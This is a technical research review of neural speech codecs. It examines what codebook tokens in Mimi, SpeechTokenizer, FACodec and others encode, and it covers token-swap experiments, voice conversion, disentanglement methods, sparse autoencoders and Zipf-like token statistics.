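Deleting the later codebooks amounts to partial decoding, which Lee and colleagues used to locate traits of the voice. Its effect on words is opposite in SpeechTokenizer and Mimi. Zhang and colleagues found that speech rebuilt from SpeechTokenizer's codebook 0 alone had only 9.6% of its words wrong. *Steering intonational tunes in text-to-speech synthesis* (Vigneaux and Cole, 2026) reports that the same deletion in Mimi left unvoiced, unintelligible sound. The study used the 32-codebook version of Mimi in Sesame's text-to-speech system CSM. Adding codebooks 1 and 2 brought back both intelligibility and the difference in pitch between questions and statements, so deletion could not separate the words from the intonation.

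Mimi's codebook 0 encodes speech sounds, as its ABX error rate shows, but the decoder may never have been trained to reconstruct speech from that codebook alone. If quantizer dropout always kept at least one acoustic codebook during training, that could partly explain why the decoder's output from codebook 0 alone is unintelligible.

### Overwriting codebook 0 in Mimi

Saloev and colleagues encoded eight TIMIT sentences by one speaker with the eight-codebook version of Mimi. They replaced either one or all of the codebook 0 tokens with a constant value, decoded the result and transcribed the audio with a wav2vec 2.0 speech recognizer.

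| Version | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Original recording | 0.194 |
| Mimi, tokens unchanged | 0.493 |
| Mimi, one codebook 0 token replaced | 0.493 |
| Mimi, all codebook 0 tokens replaced | 0.701 |

Replacing every token raised the error rate by 0.208. Eight TIMIT sentences contain about 70 words, so this is roughly 15 extra errors. Replacing a single token had no effect, which Saloev and colleagues take as a sign that the other seven codebooks compensate for the change. However, one token covers only 80 ms and could hardly affect more than a word or two, so this result would be likely even if they did not.

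The error rate for unchanged tokens is surprisingly high. Saloev and colleagues attribute it to differences between TIMIT and Mimi's training data. But *FocalCodec* (2025), which introduces another codec, reports that Mimi added only 5.7% of word errors on LibriSpeech, with just five codebooks and Whisper as the recognizer. The wav2vec 2.0 recognizer may cope badly with decoded speech. If so, it could also exaggerate the damage from replacing tokens.

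Ballier and colleagues did a similar test by ear. They replaced Mimi's codebook 0 tokens with arbitrary numbers between 1 and 100, and the speech sounded very similar to the original. When they altered all eight codebooks, they heard noise and unintelligible words. The test was informal, and they don't report how many people listened.

The two results are compatible. Mimi's acoustic chain approximates the whole latent, so it can supply the speech sounds when codebook 0 is wrong. The speech may then sound much the same to a person but be slightly less clear, so a recognizer that already gets half the words wrong will miss more of them. A person who knows the sentence also has an easier task than the recognizer. Saloev and colleagues also replaced the tokens differently, using the same token in every frame.

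### Exchanging tokens between matched recordings

Vigneaux and Cole provide much stronger evidence that Mimi's decoder gets the words from the acoustic codebooks. They had CSM generate short sentences in ten voices, then swapped tokens for only the final word between two sentences in the same voice, such as "They honored Melanie" and "He modeled Harmony". They then checked which name a speech recognizer transcribed. Each row below covers 180 recordings.

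| Taken from the other sentence | Original name heard | Other name heard |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | – |
| Codebook 0 | 97% | 0% |
| Codebooks 1–31 | 0% | 77% |

Swapping in codebook 0 tokens from another sentence did no measurable harm. So the constant token in Saloev and colleagues' test may have done damage because it was unnatural, rather than because the words were missing from codebook 0. Their version of Mimi also had only seven acoustic codebooks, so more of the information may have had to come from codebook 0.

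Intonation also depended on the acoustic codebooks (1 to 31). For each voice and sentence, Vigneaux and Cole generated a statement and a question, then exchanged tokens over the final word. Exchanging the acoustic tokens moved the pitch pattern 99% of the way from one to the other. Exchanging codebook 0 tokens moved it 0%, although 80% of them had changed. Codebook 1 alone accounted for 23%, and codebooks 1 to 7 had as much effect as the full set. The spectrogram of the final word changed by an average of 1.7 decibels when codebook 0 tokens were exchanged and 11.3 decibels when acoustic tokens were.

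CSM's language model still relies on codebook 0. Its large Transformer computes an internal state for each frame and selects the codebook 0 token. A smaller Transformer uses both to generate codebooks 1 to 31. When Vigneaux and Cole gave the smaller Transformer the codebook 0 tokens from another sentence but kept the original internal states, the speech recognizer transcribed the original name in 6% of cases and the other name in 7%. When they replaced the internal states as well, it transcribed the other name in 76%. The smaller Transformer therefore needs both inputs to produce the right word. The internal state was enough for intonation. Replacing it moved the pitch pattern 98% of the way to the other sentence's, while replacing the codebook 0 tokens moved it 1%.

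Lu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *SCIC*, exchanged codebooks between a recording and an altered copy with a different pitch or loudness but the same timing. Their codec, from Alibaba's Qwen3-TTS, has 16 codebooks. They measured how much of the change came across:

```
transfer = (pitch after exchange - original pitch) / (altered pitch - original pitch)
```

If the original is at 200 Hz, the copy at 220 Hz and the result at 210 Hz, the transfer is 50%. A reverse test measured how much of the change disappeared when the altered contribution was removed from the copy.

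Codebook 0 transferred almost none of the change in loudness or pitch. Codebook 1 alone transferred 84% of the change in loudness, and codebooks 1 to 3 together transferred 94%. Pitch required many more codebooks. Codebooks 1 to 4 transferred 53% of the change in pitch, and codebooks 1 to 10 transferred 95%.

Exchanging codebooks 1 to 4 one at a time gave pitch transfers of −5.0%, −0.1%, 3.7% and 2.1%, which add up to less than 1%, while exchanging all four together gave 53%. A researcher who changed only one codebook at a time would wrongly conclude that none of them affects pitch much. Lu and colleagues therefore warn against treating the percentages as shares of information that can be added up.

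### Voice conversion

Most experiments that swap tokens between recordings have aimed to convert one voice into another. They take the codebook 0 tokens from a source recording, which should supply the words, and the later codebooks' tokens from a reference recording by another speaker, which should supply the voice. When Zhang and colleagues tested SpeechTokenizer this way, taking more codebooks from the reference transferred more of the voice but lost more of the words. They apparently used a single source sentence with references from 107 other speakers, so their figures may depend a good deal on that sentence.

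Two later papers, *FocalCodec* (2,521 examples) and *Kanade* (1,000 examples), used more varied material and found more damage. The last column gives a program's estimate of how natural the result sounds, from 1 to 5. Real speech scored about 4.1.

| Test | Codec | From the reference | Word error rate | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | SpeechTokenizer | Codebook 1 | 2.6% | – |
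| *FocalCodec* | SpeechTokenizer | Codebook 1 | 20.3% | 1.49 |
| Zhang and colleagues | SpeechTokenizer | Codebooks 1–7 | 35.4% | – |
| *Kanade* | SpeechTokenizer | Codebooks 1–7 | 74.7% | 1.54 |
| *FocalCodec* | Mimi | Codebooks 1–4 | 110% | 2.40 |
| *Kanade* | Mimi | Codebooks 1–7 | 120.3% | 3.09 |
| *FocalCodec* | EnCodec | Codebook 1 | 86.5% | 1.24 |

An error rate can exceed 100% because extra words count as errors. *Beyond Fixed Frames* (2026) lists the same figures as *FocalCodec* for these codecs, so it is not a separate replication.

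With Mimi, the Kanade team found that the output had lost nearly all of the original words and reproduced the reference recording instead. Listeners rated its voice similarity at 81.7 out of 100, higher than for Kanade's own conversions, but only because they were hearing more or less the reference recording itself. A high similarity score therefore doesn't show that the conversion succeeded unless the output also keeps the source's words.

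PAST and DualCodec, two other codecs with a specially trained codebook 0, had error rates of 22.9% and 21.5%. The Kanade paper concludes that linguistic content leaks into the later codebooks of all four codecs. Mimi's later codebooks do carry the words, since the reference sentence came back in its output. The evidence for SpeechTokenizer is weaker. Its output scored badly on naturalness, and listeners rated its similarity to the reference voice at only 35. Speech that resembles neither recording could also result from a decoder that can't handle tokens mixed from two recordings.

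### Unfamiliar combinations

Eight Mimi tokens can combine in 2^88 ways, and training covers only the tiny fraction that real recordings produce. An edit can easily create a combination that the decoder has never processed. If removing a token produces noise, the token may have encoded something essential, or the decoder may have failed on unfamiliar input.

The problem is worse in a serial chain, where each codeword is a correction to the ones before it. Suppose codebook 0 contains the values 0 and 10, and codebook 1 contains −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. Two recordings of the same vowel have latents of 4 and 6, which the codec encodes as 0 + 4 and 10 − 4. Putting the second recording's codebook 0 value into the first gives 10 + 4 = 14, which is far from both latents, so the edit ruins the vowel even though both tokens came from recordings of it.

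Vigneaux and Cole swapped the codebook 0 tokens of a question and a statement that had the same words and the same voice. In Fish Audio S2, whose codec uses a serial chain of ten codebooks, the swap raised the word error rate from 13.0% to 22.8%. In CSM, which uses Mimi's parallel design, the rate rose only from 25.7% to 26.6%. They suggest that S2's new codebook 0 tokens no longer matched the corrections in the later codebooks.

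Voice conversion also has a timing problem. The source and reference sentences have different lengths, so Zhang and colleagues cut the reference tokens short or repeated them from the start. A vowel in the source may then coincide with a pause in the reference. *Exploring Token-Space Manipulation in Latent Audio Tokenizers* (Paissan, Della Libera and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a tokenizer whose tokens can each summarize the whole recording instead of one frame. Swapping selected tokens changed the speaker's identity or the background noise.

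A constant value in codebook 0 is also unnatural because real speech never produces the same token for a whole sentence while the other codebooks keep changing. Mimi's decoder contains a Transformer that draws on earlier frames, so the repeated token could also affect how it decodes later ones.

These problems make failed edits hard to interpret, but they cast less doubt on edits that produce a specific, intelligible result. An unfamiliar combination of tokens could easily turn "Melanie" into noise, but it is very unlikely to accidentally turn it into "Harmony" in 77% of cases.

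### Better controls

The most useful control takes replacement tokens from real speech that matches the original in everything except the property under study. To test intonation, for example, a speaker could record a sentence twice as a statement and once as a question. Swapping tokens between the two statements would show how much damage swapping itself does, and any further change when tokens are swapped with the question would be due to intonation. The recordings should also match in timing, as Lu and colleagues' altered copies did.

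As a similar check on their language model experiments, Vigneaux and Cole had the smaller Transformer regenerate codebooks 1 to 31 from its original inputs, with new random choices. This replaced at least 95% of the tokens but moved the pitch pattern by only 1%. The word error rate rose from 26% to 34%, so they used 34% as the baseline for their other edits.

When no matched recording exists, researchers could at least choose plausible replacement tokens. *Tokens Change, Structure Endures* (2026), a paper on watermarking generated speech, counts which tokens replace the originals when Mimi decodes speech and re-encodes it. Replacements drawn from these counts should leave the speech almost unchanged. If they damage it as much as arbitrary tokens do, the damage is weak evidence of what the original tokens encoded.

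No one seems to have published a comparable exchange experiment on SNAC. Replacing one of its codebook 0 tokens could invalidate the six finer tokens that correct it. The decoder also adds random noise, so researchers would need to decode each edit several times to isolate its effect.

Another control, which takes more compute, is to retrain the decoder on the edited tokens. Researchers could train Mimi's decoder with codebook 0 fixed at a constant value and repeat Saloev and colleagues' test. If the error rate fell back to 0.493, the extra errors occurred because the original decoder hadn't been trained with that constant value. If it stayed near 0.701, codebook 0 probably carries information that the decoder can't get from codebooks 1 to 7.

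## Can content, voice and prosody be pulled apart, by design or afterwards?

The training of Mimi and SpeechTokenizer does not penalize a codebook for holding the wrong kind of information, and Mimi's acoustic codebooks carry both words and intonation. Some other codecs add such a penalty or give each kind of information its own quantizer. Another approach leaves the codec unchanged and trains a second model to separate content, voice and prosody in the codec's tokens or vectors.

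### A quantizer for each attribute

*NaturalSpeech 3* (Ju, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a text-to-speech system built around a codec called FACodec. The codec's encoder produces 80 latents per second, which go to three quantizers in parallel: one with two codebooks for content, one with a single codebook for prosody, and one with three codebooks for "acoustic detail". The six codebooks have 1,024 entries (10 bits) each, so the bitrate is 80 × 6 × 10 = 4,800 bits per second. Another network summarizes the voice of the whole recording in one continuous vector. The decoder adds up the three quantized outputs and uses the voice vector to adjust the sum.

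Three parallel quantizers could still all encode the same information, so the team added four measures:

- Each quantizer first reduces the latent to eight numbers, which limits how much it can pass on.
- The content codes have to predict the phoneme in each frame, the prosody codes the normalized pitch, and the voice vector the speaker.
- Gradient reversal penalizes information in the wrong place.
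- Training randomly drops the detail codes, so the decoder has to learn to manage with content, prosody and voice.

Gradient reversal uses a small classifier that tries to predict, for example, the phoneme from the prosody codes. If L is the classifier's error, the two networks update their weights in opposite directions:

```
classifier:  w ← w - η × ∂L/∂w
encoder:     v ← v + η × λ × ∂L/∂v
```

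Here η is the step size and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training updates the classifier's weights w to lower its error and the encoder's weights v to raise that error. FACodec uses this method to try to remove phonemes from the prosody codes, pitch from the content codes, both from the detail codes, and speaker identity from the sum of all three. But the encoder is only trained against that particular classifier, so a new one trained later on the finished codes may still recover the information.

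The separation seems to have reduced sound quality only slightly, if at all. On PESQ, an automatic quality score with a maximum of about 4.5, FACodec scored 3.47. SoundStream, which the team retrained at the same bitrate, scored 3.03, and DAC scored 3.52 at a slightly lower bitrate. The comparison somewhat favours FACodec, though, because its bitrate excludes the voice vector and its training required phoneme labels.

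To convert a voice, FACodec keeps all the codes of the source recording and takes only the voice vector from the target speaker. Ju and colleagues measured a similarity of 0.86 between the converted and target voices. In the converted speech, 3.46% of words were wrong, compared with 3.25% in the original recordings. When they removed the eight-number bottleneck, similarity fell to 0.73 and the result sounded like a mixture of the two speakers. When they removed gradient reversal from the detail codes, they could hear some of the words and pitch in speech rebuilt from only those codes and the voice vector.

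### Outside tests of FACodec

*Kanade* tested FACodec and three other codecs that pair a token stream with one vector or code for the whole recording. It trained a network to identify VoxCeleb1 speakers from each part separately. The last two columns come from its voice conversion test, in which listeners rated similarity to the target out of 100.

| Codec | Speaker identified from the tokens | Speaker identified from the global part | Words wrong after conversion | Similarity to the target |
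|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACodec | 76.8% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 62.6 |
| TiCodec | 56.2% | 4.3% | 0.5% | 68.0 |
| BiCodec | 0.5% | 27.0% | 1.2% | 71.4 |
| Kanade, 25 Hz | 0.3% | 78.6% | 0.7% | 77.1 |

FACodec's tokens therefore still identify the speaker most of the time, even though it was trained to prevent this. Its voice vector scored only 0.3%, but changing the vector changes the voice, so it probably stores the voice in a form that this network couldn't read. The token score seems to cover all six codebooks, so the speaker information could be mainly in the detail codes. *Universal Semantic Disentangled Privacy-preserving Speech Representation Learning* (2025), a privacy study, suggests that the content and prosody codes contain some too. In its test, an attacker could single out the speaker more easily with FACodec than with EnCodec, which isn't designed to separate the voice.

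Kanade does not use gradient reversal. One branch turns the middle layers of WavLM into a single token per frame, another turns the first layers into a vector for the whole recording, and the decoder needs both. The tokens hold very few bits, and the vector can carry the voice without using any of them, so training favors putting the voice there. With 12,800 possible tokens at 25 Hz, Kanade uses about 340 bits per second, one fourteenth of FACodec's bitrate. FACodec's tokens have enough room to store the voice, and its reconstruction loss encourages this. A tight limit on bits may therefore separate voice from content better than an adversarial penalty does. But the two codecs also differ in many other ways, and the Kanade team was testing its own design.

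The tight limit lowers the quality of the rebuilt speech, which listeners rated at 75.0 for Kanade and 81.4 for FACodec. *SDP-Codec* shows a similar trade-off. A probe identified the speaker from its tokens 4.5% of the time, compared with 46.1% for MSRCodec, another codec designed to separate the voice. But 3.1% of words were wrong in SDP-Codec's rebuilt speech, compared with 1.7% in MSRCodec's. The probe chose among more than 2,000 speakers, so even 4.5% is roughly a hundred times the rate expected from guessing.

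MSRCodec has separate streams for content and prosody. A probe identified the speaker in 15.2% of cases from the content stream alone and in 39.4% from the content and prosody streams together. Some of this speaker information may be avoidable leakage, but a codec can't remove all of it from the prosody stream without losing some of the prosody.

### Subtracting the content

Aihara, Masuyama and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Disentangled Neural Speech Codecs from Self-Supervised Representations*, separated the three attributes without phoneme labels, pitch labels or gradient reversal. They started from the outputs of WavLM's sixth layer, which give a vector w_t every 20 ms, and split them by arithmetic:

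```
c_t  = the nearest of 1,000 fixed cluster centers to w_t       content
r_t  = w_t - c_t
m, s = mean and standard deviation of r_t over the recording   speaker
p_t  = (r_t - m) / s                                           prosody
```

A linear layer then reduces p_t to eight numbers, and two codebooks of 1,000 entries quantize the result. Another set of codebooks quantizes m and s once per recording.

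Suppose the vectors are single numbers and the cluster centers are 10 and 30. One speaker's frames are 11, 33 and 12. Their nearest centers are 10, 30 and 10, and subtracting these leaves 1, 3 and 2. These remainders have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.82, so subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives prosody values of −1.2, 1.2 and 0. A second speaker, whose voice adds 4 to every frame, produces 15, 37 and 16. The centers and prosody values stay the same, and the mean rises from 2 to 6. But if the voice adds 12, the first frame becomes 23, which is closer to 30 than to 10, so the separation fails because the voice has changed a content token.

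The content tokens use 500 bits per second, the prosody tokens use 1,000, and the speaker code uses 1,280 bits per recording. Rebuilt speech scored 3.88 on ViSQOL, while SNAC, which Aihara and colleagues trained on the same data, scored 4.01 at 1,050 bits per second. Separation therefore took more bits and gave slightly worse sound.

The voice conversion test replaced the source's speaker code with one from a single recording of the target. The converted speech had a word error rate of 2.6%, compared with 1.9% for the originals, and its pitch had a correlation of 0.76 with the source's. A speaker verification system had an equal error rate of 5.6% on the converted speech and 1.1% on real recordings, so some of the target's voice was missing. Using a smaller speaker code of 160 bits raised the equal error rate to 12.1%. The test used only two target voices, one male and one female.

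On a two-dimensional plot, the prosody codes grouped by normalized pitch but not by speaker. In one example, holding the prosody codes fixed for the second half of a sentence flattened the pitch there and left the speech sounding natural. Aihara and colleagues did not show whether the content tokens identify the speaker, but the tokens may well do so, since HuBERT's clusters do. The prosody codes could also contain details of pronunciation, because they encode whatever remains after the content and the constant part are removed.

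### What a successful swap can't show

Voice conversion tests whether the decoder takes the voice from the intended stream, but the other streams may also contain traces of the voice that the decoder ignores. *Beyond Cross-Reconstruction* (Grundhuber and Habets, 2026) therefore recommends training the same small probe on each stream and comparing the scores.

One codec splits its latent into 64 numbers for the speech, including the speaker's voice, and 64 for the acoustics of the room. A probe choosing among 100 speakers was right 83.1% of the time from the speech half and 26.3% from the room half. For reverberation time, which is how long an echo takes to die away, a probe's predictions had a correlation of about 0.9 with the true values from the room half and still above 0.75 from the speech half.

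Grundhuber and Habets attribute the difference to how the codec was trained. Training exchanged the room halves of recordings by different speakers, so any trace of the voice in a room half would make the output worse. It did not penalize traces of the room in the speech half. They describe speaker identity as effectively confined to the speech half, but this somewhat overstates the separation, because a probe could still identify the speaker from the room half with 26.3% accuracy, far above the roughly 1% expected from guessing. Their probes were simple and averaged over time, so both halves may contain more information than these figures suggest.

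The same problem affects tests that decode one stream by itself. *DisCo-Speech* (2025) presents a codec with separate content, prosody and timbre representations. Speech rebuilt from the prosody codes alone had the rhythm and intensity of the original but no intelligible words. The prosody codes might still contain information about the words, which the decoder doesn't use because it gets the words from the content codes.

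### Translating tokens into named attributes

AnCoGen is a Transformer that translates speech into a list of attributes and back. Sadok, Leglaive and colleagues (2025), in *AnCoGen*, first designed it for spectrograms, and Sadok and colleagues then adapted it to the tokens of SpeechTokenizer and BigCodec. The codec version works with four attributes, all of which come from existing tools:

- content, as HuBERT cluster numbers
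- pitch
- loudness
- speaker identity, from a speaker recognition model

During training, the model receives the codec tokens and the attributes of the same recording with parts of both hidden, and it learns to predict the hidden parts. In the original design, a share p of one representation is hidden along with a share 1 − p of the other. Later in training, one of the two is hidden completely. The trained model can predict the attributes from the codec tokens, as in the earlier tests of content and pitch, or the codec tokens from the attributes.

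To convert a voice, Sadok and colleagues translated a recording's tokens into attributes, replaced the speaker identity, translated the attributes back into tokens and decoded those with the codec's ordinary decoder. Similarity to the target voice, tested on ten speakers from LibriSpeech's test set, was 0.74 for SpeechTokenizer and 0.68 for BigCodec, compared with 0.72 for the spectrogram version.

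These scores may reflect the limits of AnCoGen more than those of the codecs. The original model represents identity as one of the 251 voices in its training data. When it reconstructed recordings of new speakers without conversion, the similarity to their own voices was only 0.75, compared with 0.90 for speakers from the training data. If the codec version has the same limit, 0.74 is about as high as it could score with new speakers. Sadok and colleagues also report no word error rate for the converted speech, so it is unclear how much of the content survived.

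AnCoGen's attributes are separate because different tools extracted them, and the model learns how the codec's mixed tokens correspond to them. It doesn't separate anything inside the codec. When generating tokens, the model has to infer anything outside the four attributes, such as breathiness or background noise. Sadok and colleagues themselves conclude that content, pitch and identity are entangled in both codecs.

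### Sparse autoencoders

With AnCoGen, researchers choose the attributes in advance. A sparse autoencoder instead looks for structure in a model's vectors without labels. The idea behind it is that a vector of 512 numbers can represent far more than 512 properties if each is a direction in space and only a few are present at a time. The autoencoder rewrites the vector as a longer list of features, most of them zero, and rebuilds the vector from that list. In the version most relevant here:

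```
z     = TopK( W_enc (u - b), k )
u_hat = W_dec z + b
loss  = ||u - u_hat||²
```

Here u is the codec's vector, b is a learned offset, and W_enc and W_dec are learned matrices. TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. If W_enc produces (0.2, 3.1, −0.4, 1.7, 0.9) and k is 2, then z is (0, 3.1, 0, 1.7, 0). Researchers hope each feature will represent one thing, such as a nasal sound or a high pitch.

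Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders*, applied this to accent in EnCodec, DAC, Mimi and SpeechTokenizer. Lee and colleagues had asked how many codebooks it takes to preserve an accent, whereas Wang and colleagues asked how the sum of all the codebooks represents accent. They averaged the vectors over each recording, trained sparse autoencoders on the averages, and used the autoencoders' features to train a linear classifier to tell North American from British speakers. In a second task, they compared North American accents with accents from outside both regions.

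They tried 16 settings for each codec. The number of features was 2, 5, 10 or 20 times the length of the codec's vector, and k was 5, 10, 25 or 50% of that length. Their measure of interpretability was the change in F1:

```
change in F1 = F1 from the sparse features - F1 from the original average
```

A change near zero means the accent information survived the conversion into sparse features. DAC lost the least in 13 of the 16 settings on the North American and British task, usually followed by SpeechTokenizer. On the other task, SpeechTokenizer lost the least in 14 of the 16 settings.

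Wang and colleagues also split z into positions and strengths. In the example above, the positions are (0, 1, 0, 1, 0), which indicate the active features but not how strongly each is active. The strengths are (3.1, 1.7), sorted by size, with no record of which features they belong to. The results below are for North American against British accents, with ten times as many features as numbers in the vector and k at 5%.

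| Codec | F1 from the original average | Change with sparse features | Change with positions only | Change with strengths only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnCodec, 6,000 bits per second | 80.2 | −20.4 | −38.9 | −25.6 |
| DAC | 79.7 | −3.4 | −9.9 | −4.8 |
| Mimi | 88.8 | −7.7 | −8.6 | −24.7 |
| SpeechTokenizer | 92.4 | −5.8 | −6.8 | −23.6 |

For Mimi and SpeechTokenizer, which were trained with a speech model as a teacher, knowing which features were active was almost enough to identify the accent. For DAC, how strongly the features were active was more informative than which ones were active. EnCodec mostly followed the same pattern as DAC, except at one of the four feature counts, where which features were active was more informative.

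Accent information was easier to extract from EnCodec at lower bitrates. At 5% sparsity, F1 fell by 7 to 10 points for the version at 1,500 bits per second and by 16 to 23 points for those at 6,000 and 12,000, although all three started from about the same F1. Wang and colleagues suggest that accent is easier to decompose with fewer codebooks.

### Does a small loss mean the features are interpretable?

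The change in F1 makes a codec look better if it had little accent information to lose. Mimi dropped from 88.8 to 81.1, which is still higher than DAC's score before its own drop. About 70% of the test recordings were North American, so a classifier that always answered "North American" would score 41.1, which is effectively the floor. EnCodec scored 41.3 with positions only, so its positions gave the classifier effectively no accent information.

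EnCodec was at a disadvantage because its vectors have only 128 numbers. With k at 5%, it had seven active features per recording, compared with 26 for Mimi and 52 for DAC and SpeechTokenizer. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this may affect the comparison between codecs. The difference in vector length doesn't affect their comparison of bitrates, because every version of EnCodec has vectors of the same length.

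A more basic problem is that the features are averaged over each recording. British and American speakers differ in how they say particular sounds, such as the vowel in "bath" or the /r/ in "car", but an averaged feature can't be traced back to the sound that activated it. The average also reflects the microphone and the room. The recordings came from 11 datasets, and if some datasets contain mostly one accent, the classifier could partly rely on recording conditions. This might explain why the strengths of DAC's features, without the features' identities, were nearly enough to tell the accents apart.

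Even without these problems, a small change in F1 shows only that a classifier can still find the accent, not that any individual feature has a meaning a person could name. Wang and colleagues call their measure "task-level" interpretability and did not examine individual features. A useful baseline would replace W_enc with a random matrix and keep the same TopK step. If accuracy held up just as well, it could not be attributed to the learned features.

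### Changing the features

In a follow-up from September 2026 with the same main title, Wang, Feng and colleagues trained the autoencoders on individual frames and tested whether changing the features changes the speech. They used the same four codecs and the tokenizer of Qwen3-TTS. For each pair of groups, such as women and men, they picked 30 features that were active more often in one group and 30 that were active more often in the other. Wherever one of these features was active, they set it to a negative value if it was associated with the original group, or a positive value if it was associated with the target group. They then decoded the result and ran classifiers for age, gender and accent on it.

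Gender edits had the clearest effect. According to the classifier, they shifted female voices to male in every codec, and they also worked well from male to female in Mimi, SpeechTokenizer and Qwen's tokenizer. Making older speakers sound younger worked in all five codecs, but making younger speakers sound older was less reliable. For accents, a stronger edit often had no more effect than a weak one, and sometimes had less.

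The edits also lowered estimated sound quality and generally raised word error rates, often most where the voice changed most. Wang and colleagues conclude that the features do not fully isolate the speaker's traits.

As a control, they changed randomly chosen features in Mimi, which shifted the classifiers' outputs less and barely affected gender. This control is weaker than it looks because inactive features stayed unchanged, and the random features were probably active much less often than the selected ones. Mimi's autoencoder had 5,120 features, at most 52 of them active in any frame, so 30 random features would include an active one in fewer than a third of frames on average. The selection formula, by contrast, favors common features. Random features that are active as often as the selected ones would make a fairer control. The clear gender shifts in both directions are stronger evidence,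 since general damage to the sound would be unlikely to make men sound female and women sound male.

Paek, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders*, came closer to finding features that can be named, although they worked with music and singing. They trained sparse autoencoders on the vectors of EnCodec, WavTokenizer and a continuous audio autoencoder, then trained linear probes to predict pitch, loudness and brightness (their stand-in for timbre) from the features. Accuracy was 75 to 87% for pitch, with 66 possible notes. For loudness, with 20 levels, it was 56 to 63% in EnCodec and 17 to 49% in the other two. For brightness, it was at most 46%.

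The probe's weights show which features contribute to a given note, and adding those weights to the features moves the sound towards that note. In one example, using a chorale chord, such edits changed one of pitch, loudness and brightness while largely preserving the other two. Paek and colleagues do not report how well the same probes perform on the codecs' original vectors. Pitch might be just as easy to predict from those vectors, in which case the sparse autoencoder would have added little.

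## Is a codec token a stable unit in the way a written word is?

Many methods for studying codec tokens, such as counting how often each token occurs or listing the contexts it appears in, come from research on text. These methods assume that a token means roughly the same thing each time and that the same thing nearly always gets the same token. Written words mostly meet both conditions. "Bank" has two meanings, but its spelling doesn't depend on the sentence before it.

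Codec tokens often fail the first condition, because a token late in a residual chain only corrects the tokens before it. They can also fail the second, both because people pronounce a phoneme in different ways and because a codec can assign different tokens to the same stretch of a recording when it encodes it twice.

### Word-like frequencies

In *Language-Statistical Analysis of Neural Audio Codec Tokens*, Park, Takamichi and colleagues (2026) tested whether the tokens of 13 codecs and tokenizers follow the same statistical laws as words. They used about ten hours of speech from each of three corpora: one English speaker, many English speakers, and one person speaking Japanese, Korean and English. They encoded each corpus clean, with white noise, and with real noise from places such as cafeterias and buses. Both kinds of noise were as loud as the speech.

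Zipf's law says that a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. If the most common word in a text occurs 6,000 times, the second occurs about 3,000 times and the third about 2,000. Park and colleagues express this as an exponent α:

```
share of distinct words that occur x times  ∝  x^(-α)
```

For words, α is about 2, so about a quarter as many words occur 20 times as occur 10 times. A higher α means a steeper drop, with fewer very common items.

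They also measured entropy, which is highest when a codec uses all its tokens equally often (2 bits for four tokens, for example).

For codecs with several codebooks, they analysed only codebook 0. They merged immediate repeats of a token and, for most codecs, calculated α from sequences of two or three tokens. These are some of the results for clean speech:

| Codec | Type | Sequence length for α | α | Entropy of single tokens (bits) |
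|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mimi | Several codebooks, distilled | 2 | 1.97 | 10.2 |
| SpeechTokenizer | Several codebooks, distilled | 3 | 2.01 | 9.3 |
| EnCodec | Several codebooks, no teacher | 3 | 2.50 | 8.0 |
| DAC | Several codebooks, no teacher | 3 | 2.72 | 8.9 |
| S3 | Trained on recognition | 3 | 2.41 | 9.3 |
| BigCodec | One large codebook | 2 | 2.88 | 12.7 |
| XCodec2 | One large codebook | 1 | 2.96 | 15.2 |
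| WavTokenizer | One large codebook | 2 | 4.48 | 11.5 |

The two distilled codecs come closest to the value for words, and the single-codebook designs are steeper. But WavTokenizer's 4.48 comes from one corpus, because the other two gave no valid fit. Sequence lengths also differ between codecs. When Park and colleagues used single tokens for every codec, α averaged 2.71 for codecs with several codebooks and 2.97 for those with one, but the difference was not significant.

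The word-like value for Mimi also applies to pairs of tokens. Mimi uses its individual codebook 0 tokens almost equally often, with an entropy of 10.2 bits out of a possible 11. English words vary far more in frequency, and "the" alone makes up several percent of most texts.

### Why the curve doesn't show word-like units

Park and colleagues call tokens "language-like" if they fit a power law well and new sequences appear more and more slowly as the sample grows. All 13 codecs met this standard on clean speech, including those trained only to rebuild the waveform. However, following a power law is weak evidence of being like a language, because power laws also describe city populations.

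*Analysis of Semantic and Acoustic Token Variability* (Ashihara, Delcroix and colleagues, 2025) compared HuBERT clusters, EnCodec and DAC on speech, music, and recordings that contained neither. Sequences of four or more tokens followed an approximate power law in all three domains. The most common codec sequences stood mainly for silence between utterances in speech, basic drum sounds in music, and low hums in the other recordings. At least four DAC tokens stood for nearly identical silence.

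Speech, music and other sounds differed more in which tokens they used. In codecs trained on all three, the differences were mostly in codebook 0, and the later codebooks were used in nearly the same way for each. This makes sense if the later codebooks mainly encode small corrections. HuBERT, which was trained only on speech, used some of its common speech tokens for music and other sounds too. So a token that goes with a particular vowel in speech could also occur in audio that contains no speech.

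The effect of noise is another reason to distrust the curve. In Park and colleagues' experiment, noise changed at least 66% of the tokens on average in the 12 codecs with decoders. Yet real-world noise changed the entropy by less than 1 bit in 11 of the 13 codecs. So the overall pattern of use can stay much the same while most of the individual tokens change.

### Collapse and explosion

Park and colleagues describe two ways noise can alter a token sequence. In a "collapse", tokens repeat more often and the next token becomes easier to predict, as when 17, 52, 301, 688 turns into 17, 17, 17, 52. An "explosion" is the opposite change. The thresholds for both are a change of one percentage point in the repetition rate and 0.1 bits in the uncertainty about the next token.

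| Type of codec | Noise | Collapse | Explosion | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several codebooks | White | 14 | 1 | 6 |
| Several codebooks | Real | 1 | 13 | 7 |
| One large codebook | Both | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| S3 | Both | 0 | 4 | 2 |

The counts are of combinations of codec, corpus and noise. White noise sounds much the same from one frame to the next, while cafeteria noise keeps changing, which may explain why the two had opposite effects on codecs with several codebooks. Codecs with one large codebook showed neither effect, but they used 33 to 75% of their codebook for clean speech and not with white noise.

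S3's tokens "exploded" in all three corpora with real noise and in one with white noise. S3 evidently doesn't ignore background noise, even though it was trained on speech recognition. However, the thresholds for an "explosion" are low, so the change can be modest, and noise this loud also makes the words harder to recognize.

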